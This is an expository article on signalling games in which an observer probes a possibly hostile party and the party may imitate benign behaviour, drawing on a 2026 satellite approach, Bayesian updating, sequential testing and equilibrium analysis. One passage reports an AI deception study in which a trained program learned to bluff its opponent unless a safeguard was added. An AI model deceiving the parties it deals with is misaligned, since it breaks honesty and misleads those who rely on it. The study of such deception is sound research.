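# Inferring whether an approaching party is hostile: hidden-type signalling games with deceptive opponents

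## The game: a hidden type, a probe and a response

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, includes models for dealing with someone whose motives are unknown. In one, an observer meets an approaching party that may be benign or hostile, a hidden fact that game theorists call the party's type. The observer must either stop the party or let it pass. Before deciding, it can probe the party by doing something, such as ordering a change of course, at least partly to see how the party responds. But a hostile party usually knows how a benign one would respond and can respond the same way. Border guards and naval patrols have long had this problem, and satellite operators now have it too.

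### An approach in orbit

In October 2026 a Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2612, closed in on ICEYE-X36, a radar-imaging satellite owned by the American arm of ICEYE, a company founded in Finland. ICEYE gives Ukraine's armed forces images of Russian airfields, naval ports and oil refineries, according to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026). A Ukrainian official who spoke to Novelly for *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* (2026) was unsure whether ICEYE-X36 is used for that work. The two spacecraft were more than 200 miles apart on Thursday 15 October and about three miles apart by Friday afternoon. LeoLabs, which tracks objects in orbit, told Novelly that the approach looked deliberate but that "the intent remains uncertain".

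Those are separate claims, and public data can settle only one of them. *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026) first tested whether the two orbits had drifted together without manoeuvres. The test takes both satellites' published orbits from some days before the encounter, runs them forward as if neither had fired its engine, and compares the predicted relative position with the observed one. Because such predictions always have some error, the study measured their error in months without manoeuvres and rejected drift only if the discrepancy was more than three times the 95th-percentile error. None of 5,087 manoeuvre-free comparisons exceeded that threshold. For every starting point two days or more before the encounter, the discrepancy was 16 to 195 times the 95th-percentile error. Without manoeuvres, the satellites would have been about 340 km apart. Instead, they stayed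 within 5 km of each other for 41 hours and came closer than 0.79 km on 18 October, at a relative speed of about 8 centimetres per second.

Buitrago Montenegro then removed the manoeuvres of one satellite at a time. The encounter still happens without ICEYE-X36's manoeuvres, but not without those of the Russian satellite, Cosmos 2612. Buitrago Montenegro reports rewriting the rule for assigning responsibility after the first run produced no verdict. The result is not close enough for this change to matter much, because removing Cosmos 2612's manoeuvres produces a discrepancy of at least 29 times the expected error, while removing ICEYE-X36's never produces more than 1.2 times.

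Cosmos 2612 approached its target deliberately, using fuel that would not be replenished. It had matched the plane of the target's orbit in May, and over five months it changed its velocity by at least 174 metres per second in total. Analysts told Novelly that this willingness to burn fuel was worrying. The fuel use rules out an accident, but we can infer much less from it about the satellite's purpose, because a satellite has to reach its target whether it was sent to inspect or attack it.

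The orbital record does not show the purpose of the approach. Buitrago Montenegro points out that an approach ICEYE had agreed to would have left the same track. ICEYE-X36 did not manoeuvre, which is consistent with an operator that had not noticed the approach, could not move the satellite, or did not mind.

Commentators interpreted the approach differently. Three days before the satellites were closest, Li (2026), in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon*, cited Russia's history of weapons tests in orbit and warned of a possible attack. American officials called the move "deliberately reckless" (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*), and Washington took the complaint to the United Nations (Livingstone, 2026, *‘The West can’t stop me’*). Wall (2026), in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft*,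 quoted someone who thought it was a show of military prowess. In Moscow, a military commentator in Российская газета's *Орбитальный контроль* (2026) said that an inspector satellite had made a lawful approach, and that it is the West that passes off spy satellites as civilian ones.

These people mostly agree about where the satellites were. If a manoeuvre is equally probable under two explanations, seeing it gives them no reason to favour one over the other, so they keep roughly the beliefs they started with.

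A response to a probe might have moved them. ICEYE-X36's operator could in principle have shifted the satellite's orbit a little and watched whether the other satellite followed. That probe would have carried a risk. Aaron Brynildson, a space lawyer, told Novelly that countries generally keep their satellites at least six miles apart, and that at closer range the risk of collision rises significantly if both move at once.

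Leaving open whether an approaching party is hostile also carries risk. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) counts more than six unexplained close approaches by Chinese and Russian satellites between January 2024 and March 2025. It also cites a result from bargaining theory: if fighting harms both sides and neither has anything left to learn about the other, they should always settle. By this reasoning, fights break out mainly because one side does not know whom it is dealing with.

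### The moves and the payoffs

The game has four moves.

1. Chance draws the type of the approaching party. The party learns its type and the observer does not.
2. The observer probes. It cannot see the type, so it has to use the same probe on everyone.
3. The party responds.
4. The observer sees the response, revises its belief (the probability it gives to the party being hostile), and stops the party or lets it pass.

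In the running example, 5% of approaching parties are hostile, and the probe is an order to change course. A benign party obeys 90% of the time and otherwise fails to, for example because it did not hear the order or misunderstood it. A hostile party that makes no attempt at disguise obeys 20% of the time. The observer loses 100 if it lets a hostile party through (a miss) and 10 if it stops a benign one (a false alarm). The hostile party gains 100 by getting through and nothing if stopped. Obeying reduces its payoff by 20 in either case, because the detour burns fuel or gives up a good position.

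| Type and response | Observer's decision | Payoff to the observer | Payoff to the approaching party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, disobeys | lets it pass | −100 | 100 |
| Hostile, disobeys | stops it | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile, obeys | lets it pass | −100 | 80 |
| Hostile, obeys | stops it | 0 | −20 |
| Benign, either response | lets it pass | 0 | no figure; the outcome it wants |
| Benign, either response | stops it | −10 | no figure; the outcome it wants to avoid |

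The example needs no other figures for the benign party because its behaviour is fixed at 90% obedience. Only the hostile party has a decision to make, and the 20% figure describes its behaviour when it isn't considering how it appears.

The table shows that the observer's payoff does not depend on the response. A party that turns when told to and then attacks does as much damage as one that sails straight on, so the response matters to the observer only as evidence. For the hostile party, obeying lowers its payoff by 20 but also affects what the observer infers. It therefore gains from obeying whenever doing so raises its chance of getting through by more than 20 percentage points.

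### Harsanyi's types

The first move, a random draw of the other party's type, looks artificial, since nobody chose the purpose of Cosmos 2612 at random. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this device in a series of papers in 1967 and 1968 to avoid an infinite regress. If the observer doesn't know what the other party wants, it has to guess. The other party's best action depends on that guess, which it doesn't know either, so it has to guess what the observer's guess is. The observer then has to guess at the other party's guess, and so on without end.

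Harsanyi solved this problem by treating the type as a random draw made at the start of the game, with probabilities that everyone knows. The party sees the result, but the observer doesn't. The observer's uncertainty about its opponent is then uncertainty about the result of a draw, which ordinary probability can handle. The probability of drawing a hostile type, 5% in the example, is the observer's prior, its belief before it has seen any response.

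A full description of the game has to specify what both types would do, even though only one of them is present. A benign captain has reason to care how a hostile captain would answer the same order, because the observer will judge the answer by comparing how the two types would respond.

The device works only if everyone agrees on the proportions of the types and the list of types is complete. Neither condition holds for satellites. No one has a base rate for hostile approaches in orbit, and a list of two types leaves out a satellite that came to show off. An observer is also unsure what the types are. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Novelly (2026), in *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite*, "There is no real understanding of what is hostile, what is escalatory."

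An opponent's type is separate from its position and velocity. The spacecraft in the simulations that Eddy and colleagues built have beliefs about where the opponent is and how fast it is moving. In one of their games, a guard protects a fixed point from a "bandit". The guard may lose sight of the bandit, but the bandit's hostility is never in doubt. Better sensors help reduce uncertainty about position and velocity, but they did not help much in determining the type of Cosmos 2612, which a commercial satellite photographed from orbit when it was about a kilometre from its target.

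### What counts as a solution

Each side's best action depends on what the other is doing, and the observer's belief depends on what it thinks each type does. The standard solution, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires all of this to fit together. It consists of a strategy for every player and a belief for the observer after every possible response, under two conditions:

- each strategy is a best reply to the others, given the beliefs, at every point where its player has to act;
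- the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, wherever that rule applies.

The last clause covers cases where Bayes' rule gives no answer. If neither type would ever disobey but a party does, the formula divides zero by zero, and the definition allows the observer to hold any belief about the party's type.

There are three kinds of equilibrium, which differ in how much the response reveals about the party's type. The first two are easiest to explain with a simplified version of the example, in which benign parties always obey and lose nothing by doing so.

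In a **separating equilibrium**, the types respond differently, so the response reveals the type. Suppose obeying reduced a hostile party's payoff by 120 instead of 20. Getting through adds only 100, so a hostile party would refuse. Benign parties would obey, and the observer could stop exactly those who refused.

In a **pooling equilibrium**, all types respond alike, so the observer learns nothing from the response. Suppose obeying again lowers a hostile party's payoff by 20, and everyone obeys. The observer's belief that a party is hostile stays at 5%, below the level (about 9% with these payoffs) at which stopping it becomes the better choice, so the observer lets everyone pass. If a party refused, the observer would take it to be hostile and stop it. A hostile party therefore obeys, because it gets 80 by obeying and nothing by refusing. The equilibrium depends on this belief about refusers,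 even though no one refuses. If the observer took refusers to be benign instead, hostile parties would refuse and avoid losing the 20.

In a **partly separating equilibrium**, the types respond differently only some of the time, so a response shifts the observer's belief without settling it. The running example has this kind of equilibrium once the clumsy 10% of benign parties are included again. Hostile parties can't all obey, because then every refuser would be benign, the observer would let refusers through, and a hostile party would do better to refuse. They can't all refuse, because then only benign parties would obey, and a hostile party could pass safely by giving up 20 to obey. Hostile parties therefore obey some of the time and refuse the rest, and the observer stops some of those who refuse and lets the others go.

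Somewhat surprisingly, a few honest mistakes by benign parties are enough to destroy the equilibrium in which everybody behaves well.

### Signalling, screening and probing

Economists have two older models of hidden types, and the probing game borrows from both.

In a signalling game, the party that knows its type moves first. The textbook case is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Workers know how able they are and choose how much education to get. Employers, who have no say in what the signal is, see the diploma and set the wage. Education can work as a signal even if it teaches nothing, provided that it is harder for less able workers to acquire.

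Screening reverses the order, and the uninformed party moves first by setting the terms. An insurer that cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones offers a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with a small excess, and lets customers sort themselves. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked this out in 1976. The insurer is bound by its contracts, so it cannot raise the price after a customer reveals something by picking the policy meant for reckless drivers.

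The probing game begins like screening, since the uninformed observer picks the test, and then becomes a signalling game, since the informed party answers and the observer reacts. Unlike Spence's employers, the observer can therefore choose a question that is awkward for one type and easy for the other. But it is not bound by a contract, as an insurer is, so it need not let an obedient party pass or stop a disobedient one. When the time comes, it will do whatever looks better for it given its belief. The other party knows this and chooses its answer accordingly. The encounter in orbit involved only signalling, since Russia chose the signal and the other side asked no question.

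The game assumes that a benign party wants the observer to recognise it, and that a hostile party wants the observer to mistake it for benign. This assumption shapes the results more than any of the numbers do. Because both types want the observer to make the same decision, and both can easily say "I am harmless", simply asking is useless. A probe has to involve something that is harder for the hostile party to do than for the benign one.

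The assumption fits smugglers and burglars well enough, but it fits Cosmos 2612 poorly. A military operator may prefer to keep a lawful inspection secret, in which case a benign party is not trying to be recognised. And if the person Wall quoted was right about the show of prowess, Russia wanted its satellite to look threatening and was not disguising it.

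## Updating the belief and choosing a probe when nobody pretends

A hostile party is easiest to recognise when it doesn't try to look benign. If the observer knows how often such a party obeys an order to change course, and how often a benign one does, the observer can use elementary probability to work out most of what to do.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, that the party is hostile. After a response, the rule is

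new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that response is from a hostile party than from a benign one. Hostile parties refuse 80% of the time and benign ones 10%, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 8. It moves the odds from 1 to 19 up to 8 to 19, which is a belief of 8/27, or about 30%. Obeying has a ratio of 20/90, or 2/9, and brings the belief down to about 1.2%.

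How high does the belief have to be before the observer should act? Call it p. Letting the party pass costs 100 if it is hostile, so the expected loss is 100p. Stopping it costs 10 if it is benign, so the expected loss is 10(1 − p). Stopping is cheaper when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above 10/110, or about 9.1%. In general:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

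To combine several responses, the observer multiplies their ratios. This assumes that the responses are independent given the party's type.

| Responses so far | Likelihood ratio | Belief | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 5% | let it pass |
| one refusal | 8 | 29.6% | stop it |
| one obeyed order | 2/9 | 1.2% | let it pass |
| one of each, in either order | 16/9 | 8.6% | let it pass |
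| two refusals | 64 | 77.1% | stop it |
| two obeyed orders | 4/81 | 0.3% | let it pass |

A party that has refused once is still more likely to be benign than hostile, because hostile parties are rare. The observer should stop it anyway, since a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. After one refusal and one obeyed order, the evidence is too close to the threshold for a confident decision. If 5.5% of approaching parties were hostile instead of 5%, the probability that this party is hostile would be 9.4%, and the observer should stop it.

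### What one order is worth

Without a probe, the observer should let everyone pass, which has an expected loss of 5 per party, compared with 9.5 for stopping everyone.

Now suppose the observer gives one order and stops whoever refuses. This catches 80% of hostile parties and stops 10% of benign ones. Misses add 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 to the expected loss per party and false alarms add 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95, for a total of 1.95. The order therefore reduces the expected loss by 3.05 per party, and the observer should give it as long as doing so adds no more than that to the loss.

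The probe produces the saving by spreading the belief out, so that some parties end up on the other side of the threshold. It doesn't raise the belief on average. A refusal, which 13.5% of parties give, lifts the belief from 5% to 29.6%, and the other 86.5% of parties bring it down to 1.2%. The average of the two, weighted by how often they happen, is exactly the 5% the observer started with. *Diffusion Approximations for a Class of Sequential Testing Problems* (2021) states this as a lemma for any experiment on a hidden quantity. An observer who expects a probe to make it more suspicious should therefore be more suspicious already.

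### When to stop probing

The observer could also probe again. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave the standard method for deciding when to stop. The observer keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios and sets two limits. It concludes that the party is hostile if the product passes the upper limit and benign if the product drops below the lower one, and it keeps probing while the product is between them.

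The limits follow, approximately, from the error rates the observer is willing to accept:

- upper limit = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false alarm rate;
- lower limit = miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate).

For a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the limits are 95 and about 0.051. Two obeyed orders give a product of 4/81, or 0.049, which is just below the lower limit, so 81% of benign parties can proceed after two orders. Two refusals give 64, which is still below the upper limit, and a third raises the product past it to 512. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The theorem applies when two hypotheses each give definite probabilities for the responses, as they do here as long as nobody pretends.

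Wald's limits leave out the prior and the losses. An observer that knows both can work with the belief directly. The problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision problem, a series of decisions in which the decision-maker sees only noisy signs of the true state. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) treats the choice of tests this way, with a hidden state that never changes. The belief contains everything in the history of probes and responses that matters for the next decision, so an observer whose belief is at 8.6% need not remember whether the refusal came first or second.

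At each belief, the observer can stop the party, let it pass, or probe again. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) describes the same loop for scientific experiments, where the experimenter first decides whether to continue and then which experiment to run. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) minimises the expected number of observations plus the expected penalty for a wrong conclusion.

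Looking only one probe ahead can give the wrong answer. Suppose each order adds 1 to the observer's loss, and a party has just refused the first. Stopping the party now has an expected loss of 7.0, because it is probably benign. A second order would reduce that loss by only 0.4, less than the 1 it adds, so an observer that plans one order at a time stops the party. If the observer instead plans for up to two more orders, and gives the third only if the party obeys the second, the expected loss from wrong decisions falls to 2.5. The orders add 1.7 on average, for a total of 4.2, well below 7.0. The second order is worth little by itself because it often leaves the belief at 8.6%, close to the threshold, where a further order is worth most.

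### Choosing the probe

When the observer can choose between probes, a common rule is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty. With two types, it is zero when the observer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the belief is 50%. In the example, the order to change course reduces entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.20 on average. A refusal raises it to 0.88 bits, because a belief of 30% is less certain than one of 5%.

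Information gain does not depend on what the observer will do with the information. After one obeyed order the belief is 1.2%, and a second order would still be informative, but neither answer would raise the belief above the threshold. The rule also leaves out how much a hostile party loses by obeying, which matters only once hostile parties start to weigh their responses.

Engineers working on self-driving cars use the rule because a car that wants to merge has a similar problem. It can't see whether the driver in the next lane will make room, but it can edge over and watch. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) simulates a car that does this. The car's belief covers aggressive, neutral and cooperative intents. Each intent can produce several behaviours. For example, a driver who means to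 yield may slow down gradually or brake hard.

The car applies Bayes' rule on two levels. It computes the probability of the latest observation under each way of driving, then averages these probabilities within each intent, weighted by how plausible each way of driving already was. It uses the averages to update its belief about intents, then updates the weights within each intent, also by Bayes' rule. It chooses its next movement to keep expected entropy low after the next observation. A separate limit rules out movements whose worst outcomes are too bad on average.

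In 500 simulated merges, the car succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82%, 87% and 92% for three earlier methods. It took 2.0 seconds to merge, while the others took between 4.7 and 6.8. At a crossroads without traffic signals, it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the best of the others.

It is unclear how much of this comes from probing. Two of the three earlier methods also probe, and the one that chooses probes to gain the most information had the lowest success rate in both settings. The simulated drivers are deterministic and react predictably to a probe, unlike real drivers. The new method failed in some dense and very fast traffic, where the car had little room to probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and sometimes crashed.

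Another difference from the probing game is that the car's movements are meant to influence the other driver as well as to reveal intent. In the merge that Chakravarty and colleagues illustrate, the belief moves from aggressive to neutral to cooperative as the other driver gives way. That driver may have been cooperative all along, or may have preferred yielding to a collision. The distinction doesn't matter for merging, but an observer trying to find out whether a ship is hostile would need to know which was true.

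In a follow-up, *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, address when to stop probing. They define clarity, a measure of how precise the car's estimate of the other driver is, as 1 ÷ (1 + the variance of the estimate), so it approaches 1 as the estimate sharpens. The planner is penalized in proportion to 1 minus clarity, which gives it less reason to probe as clarity rises. They prove that, apart from solver error, the performance the car will give up to gain information can't exceed a fixed multiple of the remaining uncertainty. Clarity also sets the safety margin, which is wide at first and narrows as the estimate improves. Unlike the first car, this one plans its probes over many steps.

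They tested the parts separately in 2,880 simulated runs, which makes the contribution of probing easier to see:

| Version of the controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores its uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| probes, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| probes, with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

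The version with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions but was slower. Probing made the car faster and more often successful, but it was safe only when combined with a margin that reflected the car's uncertainty.

The full controller's advantage over other methods was much larger in information gained than in safety. Over 500 merges, it gained about three times as much information as the best competitor (0.58 nats against 0.19, where a nat is about 1.44 bits). It completed 94.6% of its merges, compared with 92.6% for the competitor, and had six collisions (1.2%) to the competitor's seven (1.4%).

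An observer can also choose a probe without measuring information. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) has a planner try out many candidate manoeuvres in a learned model of how other drivers react, and score each by its expected cost. If the model can't predict what the other driver will do after a manoeuvre, more of the possible outcomes are collisions and the manoeuvre scores badly. Manoeuvres that provoke a clear reaction score better, so the planner probes without being instructed to. This is closer to the calculation in the running example, which values an order by how much it saves.

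Their probing car had no collisions in 20 simulated merges from a slip road, while four variants built on the same model and planner had between two and five. Some of these variants crashed because they were too confident that the approaching driver would yield. Twenty runs is a small sample, though. A car that crashes in one merge out of ten on average would still have a 12% chance of completing all 20 without a collision. In a second setting, merging into an adjacent lane, the probing car succeeded 75% of the time and the variants between 37.5% and 62.5%. Neither 37.5% nor 62.5% of the 20 runs that Mustafa and colleagues report is a whole number, so some runs are probably missing from the count.

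### Refusing an order and not hearing it

A captain who never heard an order looks just like one who ignored it. The example allows for this by assuming that benign parties fail to obey 10% of the time. But the observer has to know that figure, and it can change with the weather.

Suppose interference keeps 30% of orders from reaching anyone. Benign parties now obey 63% of the time and hostile ones 14%. The likelihood ratio of a refusal drops from 8 to 2.3, and a refusal raises the belief only to 10.9%. When interference blocks slightly more than 40% of orders, a refusal no longer raises the belief above the threshold, so a single order can't change the observer's decision. An observer that kept using the old ratio would stop many benign parties that never received the order.

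Repeating the order helps much less if a broken radio causes the failures than if each failure is a separate accident. Suppose every benign party that fails to obey has a broken radio and will miss every later order too. Two refusals then have a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.1 = 6.4, and the belief that the party is hostile is 25%. If the failures were independent, the ratio would be 64 and the belief 77%. The 25% is lower than the belief after a single refusal, because a hostile party sometimes obeys the second order and a benign party with a broken radio never does. The observer would do better to signal another way, such as with lights.

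Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the version studied, noise sometimes flips a player's intended move before it takes effect, so a player who sees a defection has to judge whether the other player meant it.

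Let ε be the chance of a flip and q the player's belief, before seeing the move, that the other side intends to cooperate. After a defection, the probability that the other side meant to cooperate is

εq ÷ [εq + (1 − ε)(1 − q)].

This is above one half only if q is greater than 1 − ε, a threshold that rises as accidents become rarer. With 10% noise, a player should attribute a defection to accident only if it was already more than 90% sure of the other's good intentions.

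Hostility is the more probable explanation when its probability exceeds one half, but the threshold for acting may be different. In the running example, the observer stops the party after a refusal even though it thinks the refusal is probably innocent.

Mahadew and Shock compared a program that infers intentions with one that takes every move at face value. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the first program did better until noise reached 25%, where the two performed equally well. The comparison somewhat favours the first program, because the researchers gave only that program the true noise rate. Most of its advantage disappeared in a different game, where neither side can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. Knowing the other side's intention matters less in that game because it would hardly change one's reply.

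When two copies of the program played each other, both cooperated in 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. Mahadew and Shock found that greater difficulty in telling accidents from hostility did not cause this drop. Over five rounds, the program could forgive up to two defections at all three noise levels. Even at 15% noise, that rule would excuse 97% of the patterns a well-meaning partner produces and only 3% of those from a hostile one.

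The partner itself had changed. Sooner or later one copy mistook an accident for an attack and defected on purpose. The other correctly recognised this as hostile and retaliated, and each then learned to expect hostility. By the program's estimates, the chance that a partner would keep cooperative intentions for five rounds fell from 79% at 5% noise to 26% at 15%. A party's type can't change this way in the running example, where chance fixes it before the encounter, but it could between two navies that meet every week.

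### Watching without probing

Many systems judge intent without probing. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) present one for combat aircraft in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*. The system uses another aircraft's movements and radar reflection to classify it as one of eight kinds, from airliner to missile. It then uses the kind and the geometry of the approach to label the aircraft hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. On simulated flights, it identified the kind correctly 88% of the time and the intent 93% of the time.

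The second figure means less than it appears to, because nobody in the simulation had an intent. The researchers assigned the labels by rule: a fighter that closes in with its nose towards the observer is hostile, an airliner that does the same is suspicious, and an airliner that doesn't is non-hostile. The system had to recover these labels from much the same features the rules use. A fighter on a routine interception would get the same label as one about to fire if both flew the same path.

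The system can handle a change of behaviour partway through, which the running example leaves out. The standard way of combining evidence over time reduced accuracy to 85%, because old evidence outweighed the aircraft's current behaviour. Bhutia and colleagues restored it to 93% by discarding the old evidence whenever it conflicted too sharply with the new. A simple classifier applied to each second of flight separately was just as accurate, although less confident when it was right.

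The system often can't tell simulated bombers from simulated airliners by watching them, because both have the same ranges of speed and turn rate. In such cases it is designed to report "one or the other", which is more useful to a pilot than a wrong guess. More of the same data would not help much. Ordering the aircraft to change course might help, if bomber crews and airline crews respond differently, but the system has no way to give that order. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model deceptive behaviour.

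## Imitation of benign behaviour and the loss of evidence

The order to change course reduced the observer's expected loss from 5 to 1.95, but only because most hostile parties revealed themselves by refusing. If the observer stops everyone who refuses and lets everyone else pass, however, a hostile party gets 0 by refusing and 80 by obeying. It should therefore imitate a benign party and obey, which makes obedience weaker evidence that a party is benign.

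### What counts as deception

Deceiving someone, in the ordinary sense, means deliberately making them believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. A captain who reports the wrong position because of a broken instrument causes a false belief but does not deceive anyone, because the captain believes the report too.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal version of this definition that Ward had developed with others. One party deceives another about a claim if

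- it intentionally causes the other's decision;
- the other falsely believes the claim;
- it does not believe the claim itself.

Under the definition, an observer infers belief and intention from behaviour alone. A party believes a claim if it acts as it would after seeing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it does, so it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed.

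In a small example war game, a signaller is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

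In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, because a retreat brings an attack. The opponent does not attack defenders because nine out of ten of them are strong.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. By the definition, it therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller knows that it is weak. It would retreat and collect the extra 1 if it were safe from attack either way, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. When Sahbane and colleagues trained a program to play the signaller against this opponent, the program learned to defend every time unless they added a safeguard against deception.

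The opponent's "false belief" is odd, though, because the opponent correctly gives a 90% probability to the signaller being strong, both before and after it sees the defence. The opponent is wrong only in the sense that it acted on the likelier possibility when the signaller was not strong.

### Hiding, bluffing and feints

Imitation differs from hiding, where the observer never sees the party. Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness*, describes how the United States looked for signs in the autumn of 1950 that China would enter the Korean War, found few, and sent its forces north. By then China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. Troops marching by day had orders to stop moving if an aircraft appeared. The American command thought there were at most about 70,000 Chinese troops there. Better reconnaissance would have helped against this concealment, but it helps much less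 against imitation, because the observer can already see the party.

The weak signaller in the war game bluffs by pretending to be more dangerous than it is, so that its opponent leaves it alone. The hostile party in the running example pretends to be less dangerous than it is. Slantchev models a party with a reason to do this. The party, strong or weak, demands a share of some prize. Its opponent either accepts or goes to war, and if it goes to war, it also decides whether to buy extra arms, which are worth their cost only against a strong enemy. A strong party would like to look strong while it bargains, to get a better deal, but weak if war comes, so that its enemy is unprepared.

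In the equilibria Slantchev focuses on, the strong party sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak one would make. It does this just often enough that an opponent that sees a modest demand is exactly at the threshold for arming. If the strong party feigned weakness more often, the opponent would arm after a modest demand, and feigning would gain nothing.

The more the enemy's extra arms would reduce the strong party's chances, the less the strong party feigns weakness. It has more to gain by catching the enemy unprepared, but the enemy also has more to gain from arming and so will arm on weaker suspicion.

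A feint conceals the place or time of an attack rather than the attacker's hostility. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) defines it as an offensive action meant to mislead a rival about where or when the main one will occur. Before the Normandy landings, the Germans knew that the Allies were hostile but not where they would attack. The Allies set up an imaginary army near Dover, with plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks, to suggest a landing at Calais. Nineteen German divisions were still at Calais after the real invasion began.

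With feints, each type imitates the other. If the Allies had planned to land at Calais, they would have wanted to look as if they were heading for Normandy. But a benign captain never wants to look hostile. Hendricks and McAfee use this test, whether each type would imitate the other, to exclude the computer maker Palm, which played down the potential of its Pilot handheld in 1996 to avoid alarming Microsoft. Palm's behaviour was imitation in the terms used here, rather than a feint, because a company with nothing new to sell would have had no reason to pretend that it had.

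Like imitation, a feint stops working once it becomes predictable. Suppose a defender can easily tell which target the larger force is threatening. If the attacker always sent that force to the wrong target, the defender would soon learn that the real target was elsewhere. The attacker therefore has to randomise, sometimes sending all its forces to the real target and sometimes sending more than half of them elsewhere. If the defender is risk-neutral, the signal then carries no information about which target matters more.

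### The equilibrium of the running example

The hostile party in the running example also has to randomise. To find how often it obeys, we first consider what happens to a party that obeys.

Even if every hostile party obeyed, only 5.5% of obedient parties would be hostile. That is below the observer's threshold of 9.1%, so the observer lets obedient parties pass however many hostile parties obey. Obeying is therefore always worth 80 to a hostile party, and it remains only to work out how the observer treats refusers.

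As before, neither always obeying nor always refusing is a stable strategy for hostile parties. If they always obeyed, the observer would let refusers pass, so a hostile party would do better by refusing. If they always refused, the observer would stop anyone who refused, and obeying would become the better choice.

So hostile parties must sometimes refuse and sometimes not, and they will do that only if both options are worth the same to them. Let s be the share of refusers that the observer stops. Refusing is worth 100(1 − s), which equals 80 when s is 0.2.

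The observer, for its part, will stop some refusers and not others only if it is indifferent, which means that its belief after a refusal is exactly at the threshold. There the odds are 1 to 10, one hostile refuser for every ten benign ones. Out of 100 approaching parties, 5 are hostile, and 9.5 benign ones refuse on average. If hostile parties obey with probability h, then

5(1 − h) ÷ 9.5 = 1/10,

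so 1 − h is 0.19. Hostile parties obey 81% of the time.

| | Nobody pretends | Equilibrium with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile parties that obey | 20% | 81% |
| Refusers that the observer stops | 100% | 20% |
| Belief after a refusal | 29.6% | 9.1% |
| Belief after an obeyed order | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 3.8% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Observer's expected loss | 1.95 | 5 |

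The detection rate is 3.8%, because 19% of hostile parties refuse and the observer stops a refuser 20% of the time. Misses now add 0.05 × 0.962 × 100 = 4.81 to the expected loss, and false alarms add 0.95 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.19. The total is 5, the same as if the observer gave no order and let everyone pass.

After a refusal, the observer is indifferent between acting and letting the party pass, so letting every refuser pass would not increase its expected loss. It already lets obedient parties pass, so its expected loss must be the same as if it let everyone through. The false alarm rate is lower only because the observer has mostly stopped acting on refusals.

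The order still lowers a hostile party's payoff from 100 to 80, but it doesn't make the observer any safer. If giving the order reduces the observer's own payoff at all, the observer shouldn't give it, and should use a probe only if it can find one that a hostile party loses more by answering falsely.

Clearer communication would not help either. In this equilibrium, hostile parties refuse 1.9 times as often as benign ones, whatever the benign rate is, because that ratio raises the belief that a refusing party is hostile from 5% to the threshold. If better radios cut the share of benign parties that fail to obey from 10% to 1%, hostile parties would refuse only 1.9% of the time. A refusal would therefore be no stronger evidence of hostility than before, and the expected loss would still be 5.

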